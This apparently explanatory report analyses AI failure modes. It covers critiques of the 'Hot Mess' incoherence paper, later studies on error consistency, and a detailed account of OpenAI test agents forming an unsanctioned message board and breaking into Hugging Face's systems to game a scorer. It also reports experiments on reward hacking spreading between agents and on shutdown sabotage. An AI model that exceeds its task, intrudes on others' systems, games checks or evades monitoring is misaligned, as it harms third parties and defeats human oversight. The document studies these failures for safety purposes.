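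The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the smaller networks were biased because they lacked ability, not because they leaned towards some other goal. If so, the fall in bias shows improving skill and is little evidence about misalignment. A reply argues that the experiment does test a common claim in the literature on AI risk, that training produces general competence before the right goal, though it is uncertain how strong the test is. In the experiment, the networks learned the right target first. But they were trained only on examples of one program pursuing one goal, so they had no other goal to learn. A language model that learns from millions of different tasks can go wrong in many more ways.

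### Why expect incoherence at all?

Hägele and colleagues offer two reasons to expect incoherent failures, though they did not test either directly. The first is that a language model produces a long chain of words or actions, each depending on the ones before, so small deviations build up unless something corrects them. They also argue that very few possible systems of this kind consistently pursue a fixed goal, so developers should not expect to get one without considerable effort.

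According to the critical essay, very few possible systems produce grammatical English either, but language models do because developers trained them to. Companies are working hard to build agents that can stick to a long task. This objection seems right, and it also applies to counting arguments about random goals, because training does not pick a system at random.

The first reason is better because it identifies a mechanism that would operate even in a well-trained model. How much that mechanism matters depends on how good models become at noticing and correcting their own deviations. Long tasks give them more need to do this, but also more opportunities.

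### What the measure leaves out

The critical essay argues that the study shifts from its technical definition of incoherence to the ordinary one, in which an incoherent agent can't follow a consistent plan. The essay gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of this model's error comes from variance, so it is extremely "incoherent" in the technical sense, but it hardly ever fails and could pursue a dangerous goal very effectively. By the same definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

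A reply to the essay adds that varying one's behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move at random a third of the time gives an opponent nothing to exploit, but scoring those moves against a fixed target would show a lot of variance. This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the measure to business, war or other contests, though not for the study's own tests, which have fixed right answers.

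Another commenter wonders how agents could be getting less coherent when they can complete longer and longer tasks. Both can happen if total error falls while variance makes up a larger share of it. Suppose an old model has a bias squared of 0.4 and a variance of 0.4, and a new one has 0.02 and 0.08. Error incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while total error falls from 0.8 to 0.1.

**Hidden goals.** A model that conceals its aims could give varied and friendly answers in a test and still act consistently on those aims when it had an opportunity. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs well-defined targets, such as exam answers or software tests, and that this limits what they can measure about hidden or open-ended goals. Most of their tests also gave the models no opportunity to pursue a goal of their own, so a model that gets a chemistry question wrong in five different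 ways has shown something about its knowledge of chemistry but little about its goals.

The study's defender argues that its results might still bear on hidden goals. A highly competent system with the wrong goal should usually know which action serves that goal best and take it every time, so its failures should be consistent, while mistakes have no such reason to be. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against a competent system with the wrong goal. This inference is reasonable if the system is openly pursuing its goal in the test, but much weaker if it is waiting to do so. The defender considers the study extremely weak evidence that far more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

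The comparison within each question does not fully establish that longer reasoning causes more varied errors, because the questions themselves might be responsible. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one has more places to branch and can lead to any of them. Long attempts would then end in more varied answers whichever model was reasoning. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the length of the reasoning without changing which arguments were available, which the split at the median does not do.

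Before anyone measured it, it was an open question whether variance would make up a larger share of error on harder tasks, because some mistakes are systematic. A model with a false belief about chemistry will make the same mistake every time, and harder questions could expose more such beliefs. One commenter thinks the result is trivial because harder tasks lead to more mistakes and there is no reason for misalignment to grow with difficulty, but this argument assumes that mistakes are always variance.

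### The revision

One of the researchers replied to the essay and conceded that calling the phenomenon "coherence" had caused confusion, and that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. The researcher acknowledged that the study had not examined how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single attempt are related, both of which matter for alignment. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence.

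The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* says that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. The revised abstract says that their failures become more incoherent, and it replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". The revised blog post calls the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence "inconsistent", and describes the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence".

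Both abstracts still suggest that future AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Hägele and colleagues take this as a reason to give relatively more attention to reward hacking. The new terms describe the measurements accurately, but they do not justify drawing conclusions about the goals of much more capable systems from exam errors in 2025.

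Hägele and colleagues describe a case in which the forecast would fail. They divide bias into two parts, one from a model that has not fully learned its training objective and one from an objective that differs from what the developers intended. Greater capability should shrink the first part, along with the variance, but it does not reduce the second. If the objective is wrong, a nearly perfect learner will therefore make almost entirely systematic errors. The researchers believe that their tasks had no meaningful fault of this kind, so the experiments could not have shown this effect.

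### What later studies found

The main challenge came in October 2026, when *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., 2026) argued that even a perfectly coherent model can give varying answers, because the question may be ambiguous. In one earlier experiment, models told to allow a shutdown often sabotaged it to finish their work, which looked like self-preservation. Most of the resistance disappeared when other researchers made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over the work.

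The model may also have no preference. In another experiment, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and their choices varied. When researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions on which a sensible agent should take a stable position, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the incoherence on a question is the entropy

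*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ.

This *H* is 0 if all the answers are compatible and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two positions. (It is unrelated to harm.)

Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, averaged 0.06, equivalent to holding 1.06 positions per question. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of questions, depending on the model. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code, the standard way to produce emergent misalignment, scored 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. When asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. A version trained to adopt Hitler's persona was as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was.

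These results fit Africa and Mani's earlier suggestion that the malice in such experiments is shallow and varies between attempts. Researchers who use these models as stand-ins for a consistently malicious system may be studying something closer to a damaged one. The insecure-code model's score on a test of school mathematics had also fallen by 16 percentage points. But other fine-tuned models contradicted themselves without losing any ability, and mixing ordinary data into the training of two of them restored their consistency.

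Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend. The table of four systems shows how both results could be true. Two answers from the system that is right 40% of the time agree 28% of the time, and two from the system that is right 90% of the time agree 82% of the time. The second system's answers are far more consistent, even though its error incoherence is higher.

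The low score of ordinary models is also compatible with the finding about long reasoning, because a model can answer consistently about drunk driving and still give varied answers to a hard physics problem. Graham and colleagues chose questions on which contradictions would be obvious, and post-training has probably covered many of these questions. They caution that a low score does not guarantee that a model is coherent.

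**Errors that repeat.** Other studies from 2026 found that many mistakes are systematic. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) had several people run the same questions with different prompts. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every person's runs on 28% of the GPQA questions, and in at least one person's runs on 50%. Some of these errors came from a bias against option D. When the researchers shuffled the options, the model they tested picked D too seldom whatever answer was there. This bias is systematic, but it isn't a goal of the model. A few of the questions also seem to have had the wrong answer marked as correct.

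*MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, used two sets of documents for each question. A version of Google's Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to make an error on the second set after an error on the first as after a correct answer. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a model from the French company Mistral. The researchers conclude that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance.

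The ratios alone do not prove this, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of a fifth of the questions right, and makes random errors on 1% of the rest. It has no false beliefs, but an error in the first set of answers still makes an error on the corresponding question in the second set about 7 times as likely. Asking the model the same question many times would distinguish random guessing from a false belief.

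*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) used repeated runs of agents on long tasks. When an agent always failed a task, it tended to take the same wrong path, which suggests it lacked the ability. Paths varied most on tasks where an agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and the paper attributes those failures to chance deviations by a capable agent. This supports part of the hot mess account of long tasks. It also shows that one model can have both systematic and random failures, so a single error-incoherence figure doesn't show which tasks need a better model and which need only better supervision.

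The coherence that matters for *G* and *w* is of a different kind, the coherence of preferences. An agent that prefers outcome A to outcome B should prefer an improved version of A to B even more strongly. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested this in 16 models by changing the options step by step. On average, the models' preferences moved in the right direction at every step in only 58.1% of comparisons. The best result in the GPT-5.4 family, 74.3%, came from a smaller model, and some much smaller models did about as well as a full-sized GPT-5.4. An earlier study had found that preferences become more coherent as models grow. The evidence does not support a confident forecast in either direction.

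### Bias, variance and the three failures

Investigators cannot reliably tell a wrong goal from incompetence by whether an AI's errors come from bias or variance. In the hospital case, the malicious, indifferent and incompetent systems all take the hospital's machines every time investigators rerun the original decision. Each has an error incoherence of 0, even though the incompetent one would stop if it understood what it was doing.

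If the idle machines are exactly as fast as the hospital's and the inventory is correct, a system with a *w* of 1 takes the idle ones every time, and the malicious system takes the hospital's every time. The indifferent system has no reason to prefer either, so it may choose at random and harm the hospital in half of the runs. Its error incoherence would then be 0.5, although its goal and its *w* never change. Investigators who saw it spare the hospital in half of the runs might mistake the harm in the others for accidents.

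A system's *w* could also vary between decisions. In the original decision, a well-informed system spares the hospital only if its *w* exceeds 1/8. If some quirk of the prompt or the reasoning pushes *w* below that level in one decision in 1,000, a system making 1,000 such decisions a day will harm someone about once a day. The system is indifferent on those occasions but otherwise adequate, and a short test would probably show only the adequate behaviour.

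To find the cause of a failure that varies, investigators have to change something and see whether the failure goes away. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a forum post from March 2026, proposes a way to distinguish three possible causes. The agent may have read a crucial fact early on and lost track of it thousands of words later. It may never have looked for the fact. Or it may have had the fact in view and acted badly because its values were wrong. Researchers could repeat the fact just before the decision, and then try prompting the agent to ask for more information. If the failure persists after both changes, the agent's values are probably the cause.

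In the hospital case, the first two causes are forms of incompetence, while the third would leave indifference or malice as the explanation. The post predicts that lost information explains most of the incoherence that Hägele and colleagues measured, especially in long attempts. That would fit the link between incoherence and the length of attempts, but the post reports no experiments.

Self-improvement can turn random errors into systematic ones. Suppose rewarding a model for agreeing with itself, as in Africa and Mani's experiments, makes it always give its most common answer. The model that was right 40% of the time, with its errors spread evenly, would then always be right. But a model that was right 30% of the time and chose the same wrong option 50% of the time would always be wrong. Its error would rise from 1.4 to 2, while its error incoherence would fall from about 0.46 to 0. A laboratory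 that tracked only how consistent its models were would record both changes as improvements.

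## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 as a test case

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI later published an account, and outside investigators read many of the agents' chains of thought. The record is therefore unusually detailed, which makes the intrusion a useful case for applying the tests for malice, indifference and incompetence.

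### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can break into software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them without some of the safeguards its products have. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

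Some of the tasks may have no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models before the incident. Those 198 make up 22% of the set, but 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

The discussion took place on an unsanctioned message board that agents set up on 8 July when they were stuck on their tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But of the 533 active on it around the peak of the attack, more than 90% took part. About 95% of the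 agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reported that Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

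### Why the agents joined

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how an automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept their answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task, but they believed this would not be enough because the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Early news reports wrongly assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

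Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 of the attackers that joined during the busiest hour. One attacker could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
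| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly motivated by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or other attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these motive labels closely. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something worth sharing.

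The low figure for helping others may understate how much the agents did for the group. They shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some ruined their own chances on a task to get information for the rest. OpenAI trains its models to work together in some settings, which could explain this behavior.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some considered whether it was ethical. The investigators found no agent that mistook it for an intended part of the test. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another held back from doing unauthorised harm to real infrastructure until a fellow agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation.

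A few agents refused to take part. One called the attack malicious, and OpenAI describes others that left the board. But ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. Some thought reporting was not their task. Others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one.

### Looking for malice

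In the reasoning that OpenAI and the investigators published, no agent treats harm to Hugging Face as an end in itself. The agents' actions also suggest that harm was not their goal. An agent that coordinated much of the cheating helped direct the attack while it hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its task. It seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection, whereas a malicious agent would still have had a reason to attack. Another agent found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but left them alone because of the "huge ethical risks".

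This evidence is weaker because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. There were about 1,300, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and the investigators worry that its summaries were too charitable. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so they could have missed spite that appears only under provocation. Being locked out might have provoked such spite. The reactions that the investigators quote were mild, but some agents mistook the lockout for an expired password or a server fault.

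Several experts objected to headlines saying the system had gone rogue. "It's not gone rogue," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Scientific American, arguing that it had cheated to do what it was asked. Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* reported similar views. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is fair if it means behaviour far from what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model developed malicious goals.

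Woodward seems right about malice but wrong about obedience. The agents were told to use only the specified flaw and that they would fail if they did anything else. OpenAI has not published the exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but the agents discussed the restriction at length.

### Indifference and a mistaken belief

OpenAI's scorer was less strict than the agents had suspected. It checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. According to OpenAI, the attack brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

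This was a serious mistake about *G*, and it looks like incompetence. Correcting it would probably have prevented the attack. But the mistake does not show that the agents gave enough weight to harm.

Suppose an agent believes that the break-in is worth 5 to its goal, when it is really worth nothing, and that it does 8 units of harm. Staying away scores 0. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Weight on harm | Believes the break-in helps | Knows the break-in is useless |
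|---|---|---|
| Adequate (*w* = 1) | Stays away, −3 | Stays away, −8 |
| Too low (*w* = 0.1) | Joins, 4.2 | Stays away, −0.8 |
| Malicious (*w* = −1) | Joins, 13 | Joins, 8 |

The agents most resemble the middle row. Their mistake gave them a reason to attack, and their low *w* let them act on it. If the scorer had worked as they thought, they would have understood their situation correctly and still attacked. A laboratory that fixed only the mistaken belief would therefore have the same problem the next time breaking into a company really did help.

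An agent with an adequate *w* could still have joined the break-in if it thought it would do no harm. The agents knew they had no permission, but some may have thought that reading a company's files hurts nobody. Telling them how an intrusion harms its victim and observing what they did next would help distinguish this explanation from an inadequate *w*. Wijk and colleagues could not try this because they had no way to query the research model.

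In a related experiment afterwards, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and system prompt from OpenAI's products. OpenAI says that its product prompts encourage models to stay within bounds. The July agents' own reasoning already included most of what such a reminder contains. If the prompt caused most of the fall, then the model without the product software and prompt failed more because it gave the limits too little weight than because it misunderstood them.

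Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* also interprets the case as indifference. It argues that training a model to complete tasks gives it goals based on success, and that these goals bring the kind of misalignment people used to illustrate with paperclips. This explanation fits the main motive well, but it fits less well with the agents that sacrificed their own success for others. Unless the group's success had become part of their goal, those agents seem to have given some weight to the interests of fellow agents and very little to those of the company they were robbing.

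The agents also did not put a consistent weight on harm. One of them proposed sending a polite email to a dataset's owner to ask for access, and first asked the others for their consent. An agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. The veto apparently came from the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials used in the attack. An email would have done far less damage than the break-in. Perhaps training had given the model a firmer rule about contacting strangers than about breaking into their servers. If so, *w* describes its behaviour in the attack only roughly.

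### The mistakes people made

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness, not a rogue agent. The company did make repeated mistakes. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and found instances of unauthorized internet access. The leaders who handled a later security incident did not know what these findings meant. On 27 June, staff responding to an alarm from a monitoring tool traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board. They advised that there was no need to stop it.

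A week later, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service that hosted the board. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents had a new board the next day. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring chains of thought, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. About a week after the break-in, OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

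The test itself also made trouble more likely. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into through the intended flaw, and OpenAI gave some agents enough computing power to keep trying for days. Agents that could do more reasoning were more likely to end up on the message board. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Scientific American that the system appeared to be neither well contained nor well monitored. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of a security company, thought the testing was normal and that the models had become capable enough for failures in testing to reach real systems.

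Newport's view explains how the agents were able to reach Hugging Face, but not why they attacked once they could. Better containment, like the lock on the hospital's machines, would have worked at any value of *w*, so we can't infer much from its absence about which kind of system OpenAI had.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to reinforcement learning. Its training runs contain a huge number of tasks, and some are accidentally broken, with a missing file or a tool that doesn't work. A model that looks for a way around the problem may find one and earn a reward for it.

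One agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice website, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself unauthorized privileges on the computer, changed the time and received the reward. Another agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it and scored highly. OpenAI searched its records and found that this sort of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

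Contact between agents seems to have developed in a similar way. OpenAI teaches its models to divide work through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool left notes in shared storage, and other agents found them and replied. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but its more serious forms, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks training reinforced this too.

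The account is plausible and agrees with Anthropic's earlier finding that cheating in training can lead to wider misbehaviour, but it is still a reconstruction. OpenAI searched old records for behaviour it already knew had ended badly, and it has not reported training a similar model without the broken tasks to see whether that model would have stayed out of Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the training.

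If OpenAI is right, its training could produce indifference without anyone choosing it, much as safety eroded in the self-modification experiments when the scores left out harm. This could happen without a reward for hurting people, and none of OpenAI's examples includes one.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The July records cannot show how much the agents influenced one another. Most of the agents that found the board were already looking for a way to cheat, so the 90% that joined the attack were not a representative sample. An experiment can control for this by deciding what each agent sees.

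*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one incorrect test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade any special trick to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. As in many of the ExploitGym tasks, there was no honest way to succeed, but here the agents had explicit instructions for what to do instead.

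Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

Seeing another agent's cheat had a much larger effect. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single example raised cheating from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1. The effect is not common to all advanced models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

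Vaid considers two explanations for the copying, and both probably play a part. The first is that agents may take the word "accepted" as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The second is that the record shows agents a method that works. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

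These explanations correspond roughly to different failures. An agent that takes "accepted" to mean that its users don't mind has misunderstood them, and better information should help. When Vaid tried a note admitting that the test was faulty, cheating fell from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% in Luna. Most of the Luna agents still broke an explicit rule after learning that a pass meant nothing, which looks more like indifference. But cheating on a practice problem does little harm, and an agent that does it might still refuse to attack a company.

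Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no work carried an "accepted" label. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. In a separate experiment, warnings were much less effective when the system had labelled a cheat "accepted". After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

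The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such label to go by, and few of them posted warnings, but they had hundreds of examples of other agents continuing. Vaid's results make it more likely that these examples drew in agents that would not have joined on their own, as the remark about "peers doing it" suggests.

### No self-improvement

The July agents were taking a test, not improving themselves. None was changing its own weights or training a successor. They came closest on the message board, where they built shared tools and left notes for others. One agent passed its research to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The incident therefore offers no evidence about whether a system would protect its goals through many versions, or whether the importance it gives to harm would drift.

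The case shows how behaviour can pass from one stage of development to the next. The research model had access to an earlier message board during training, and its agents built a new one when OpenAI tested them. Such habits could also pass to later models if a laboratory let agents produce the training material for their successors.

Vaid's experiments give mixed evidence about how easily cheating carries over. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Of the fresh agents that took over with only a predecessor's notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on their second problem. Little of the habit seems to carry over through notes alone. Nobody has tested whether more would carry over if a successor were trained on the accepted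 cheats.

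## Which failures safety work should put first

After the July intrusion, OpenAI could correct its agents' beliefs about the scorer, change what its training rewards, or build stronger containment. Each addresses a different part of the problem, and even a rich company has to decide which to do first. The most frequent or most frightening failure does not necessarily deserve the most effort.

### Probability, detection and loss

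Let *p* be the probability that a failure occurs in some period, *c* the share of such failures that people catch in time, and *L* the loss when they miss one. If a failure that people catch in time costs nothing, the expected loss is

*p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*.

The numbers in this example are invented, including the units of loss.

| Failure | Probability | Caught in time | Loss if missed | Expected loss |
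|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent | 0.30 | 99% | 10 | 0.03 |
| Indifferent | 0.05 | 80% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Malicious | 0.002 | 60% | 5,000 | 4 |

Incompetent failures are six times as likely as indifferent failures here, but their expected loss is more than 300 times smaller because people catch nearly all of them and the few they miss do little damage.

Small changes to the estimates can reverse the order of malice and indifference. Malice would rank equal to indifference if its probability were 0.005 instead of 0.002, and the experiments on emergent misalignment are consistent with a much larger revision. But if a loss of 1,000 represents human extinction and nothing could be worse, the loss from malice is also 1,000 and its expected loss falls to 0.8.

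No source gives the real numbers, and expert opinion provides only indirect evidence about them. Sam Clarke and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2021 about scenarios for an AI catastrophe, but one scenario can involve several failures, as Christiano's second does. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, charities and universities. It assesses how oversight of AI is likely to change, which bears on *c* but not on *p*.

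The failure with the largest expected loss is not always the best one to work on, because some risks are easier to reduce than others. Suppose a laboratory can fund only one of the four projects below, whose effects are invented.

| Project | Effect on expected loss | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate records for the system to use | Incompetent failure falls by 90% | 0.027 |
| Training that penalises harm | Indifferent failure falls by 5% | 0.5 |
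| Training that never rewards sabotaging rivals | Malicious failure falls by 25% | 1.0 |
| Stronger containment | All three fall by 8% | 1.12 |

Indifference is the biggest danger in this example, but the project aimed at malice prevents twice as much loss as the one aimed at indifference. Containment prevents slightly more loss than either, even though it reduces each problem by less than a tenth.

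### When incompetence comes first

Now suppose people catch only 90% of incompetent failures, and a missed one can cause a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from incompetence becomes 0.30 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 30, three times that from indifference. Improving the system's records then becomes by far the best of the four projects.

This result requires both changes. Worse detection alone raises incompetence's expected loss from 0.03 to 0.3, and greater damage alone raises it to 3, which is still below the expected loss from malice. If a missed failure causes a loss of 1,000, incompetence ranks first only when people catch fewer than about 96.7% of cases.

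The ranking therefore depends on whether incompetence can cause irreversible harm, and on how often people notice mistakes in time. A system that controls weapons could cause such harm, as could one that makes a bad edit to its successor's values, but an agent that deletes someone's email could not. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary testing to make such mistakes rare, which is reasonable for most products but less so where AI does the testing.

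Slop in safety research also makes losses harder to attribute to a failure mode. A mistaken safety report does damage only through the indifferent or malicious successor that the laboratory releases because of it, so the loss appears in that successor's row of the table.

In the first table, people catch 80% of indifferent failures. If better checking of safety research raised that share to 90%, the expected loss from indifference would fall from 10 to 5. That reduction is more than 150 times the entire expected loss the table lists for incompetence. So a laboratory could believe that incompetent systems seldom do serious harm directly and still have good reason to work first on the incompetence of its AI researchers.

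The evidence on detection is not very encouraging. OpenAI staff misjudged early signs of the Hugging Face intrusion, and California's attorney general says there have been many other escapes. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the state sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments. Even an accurate count of known incidents would not be enough to calculate *c*, because it would leave out the failures nobody noticed.

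### Three copies and a vote

Engineers often add backup parts to a system so that one part can fail without causing an accident. How well this works for AI depends on why the system fails.

In the hospital case, the laboratory might have three copies of its system vote on whether to take the machines, and follow the majority. If each copy independently misreads the records 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time, and a majority of five would be wrong even less often.

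But if all three copies use the same inventory, and it is wrong 10% of the time, the majority will also be wrong 10% of the time, no matter how many copies are added. A model from another developer might help if it gets its information from a different source and does not share the copies' blind spots.

If the copies are indifferent and know about the hospital, they will vote every time to take its machines, because those are the fastest. Averaging has the same limitation because it reduces only the scatter in a model's answers.

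When all copies of a system share a fault, testing can do better than voting among the copies because it compares the system's choice with the right one rather than with another copy's. Testing also works against a system that is openly indifferent. The testers only have to include a case in which the most useful machines belong to somebody who needs them.

Testing works worst against a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Such a system may leave a hospital's machines alone in a thousand trials, then take them in real use. The trials would then be worse than useless, because they would give the laboratory a reason to trust the system. Malicious systems could do this, and so could indifferent ones if failing the test would interfere with their goals. To catch either kind, people have to monitor its behaviour in real use or examine its internal workings.

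### What each kind of work protects against

| Kind of work | Malicious | Indifferent | Incompetent | Helps with all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better training goals | Removes some causes | Main remedy | Little effect | No |
| Interpretability | May reveal the motive | May reveal that the system knew of the harm | May reveal a false belief | Yes, if the tools are reliable |
| Verification of AI research | May expose sabotage | May expose cheating | Main remedy for slop | Yes, in research |
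| Security and containment | Limits damage and keeps saboteurs out | Limits damage | Limits damage | Yes |
| Monitoring | May reveal a hostile plan | May reveal forbidden actions | May reveal mistakes | Yes, while the system remains readable |
| Limits on malevolent design | Main remedy for deliberate malice | Little effect | Little effect | No |
| Slower development | Buys time | Buys time | Buys time | Yes, if people use the time |

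Better training goals are meant to raise *w*. Developers can remove broken tasks that reward a model for getting around restrictions, and reward the model for reporting such tasks. But a system with excellent values can still have an out-of-date inventory.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can help with any of the failures and help investigators tell them apart. If a system's internal activity shows that it recognised the hospital before taking the machines, correcting the inventory will not change its behaviour. Wang and colleagues' "toxic persona" feature suggests that investigators might detect a malicious character in a similar way, although finding a feature in a model already known to misbehave is easier than finding a new one in a model that seems fine.

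Verifying AI research means checking the work itself, for example by repeating experiments or having people rebuild an argument from its evidence. Verification is weakest on fuzzy questions, such as whether a set of safety tests would reveal every important fault.

Limits on malevolent design target people who would make AI dangerous on purpose, for example by controlling who can retrain a powerful model. Anyone who shares Yampolskiy's view that deliberately dangerous AI is the most important problem would put these limits first. These limits do little about a system that becomes indifferent through a laboratory's ordinary training. Security overlaps with them because a thief who copies a model's weights can retrain it without the developer's safeguards.

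Slower development doesn't fix any faults by itself, but it gives other kinds of safety work more time to succeed. Suppose each day of testing exposes a tenth of a new model's undiscovered faults. Two weeks of testing would expose 77% of them, and 60 days would expose more than 99%. But if a tenth of the faults never appear in tests, because the model hides them or the tests share a flaw, testing can't expose more than 90% however long it lasts. Extra time is therefore most useful when developers also use it to improve their methods.

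### OpenAI's new requirements

In August 2026, OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it), Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company paused some of its work again from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to EconoTimes.

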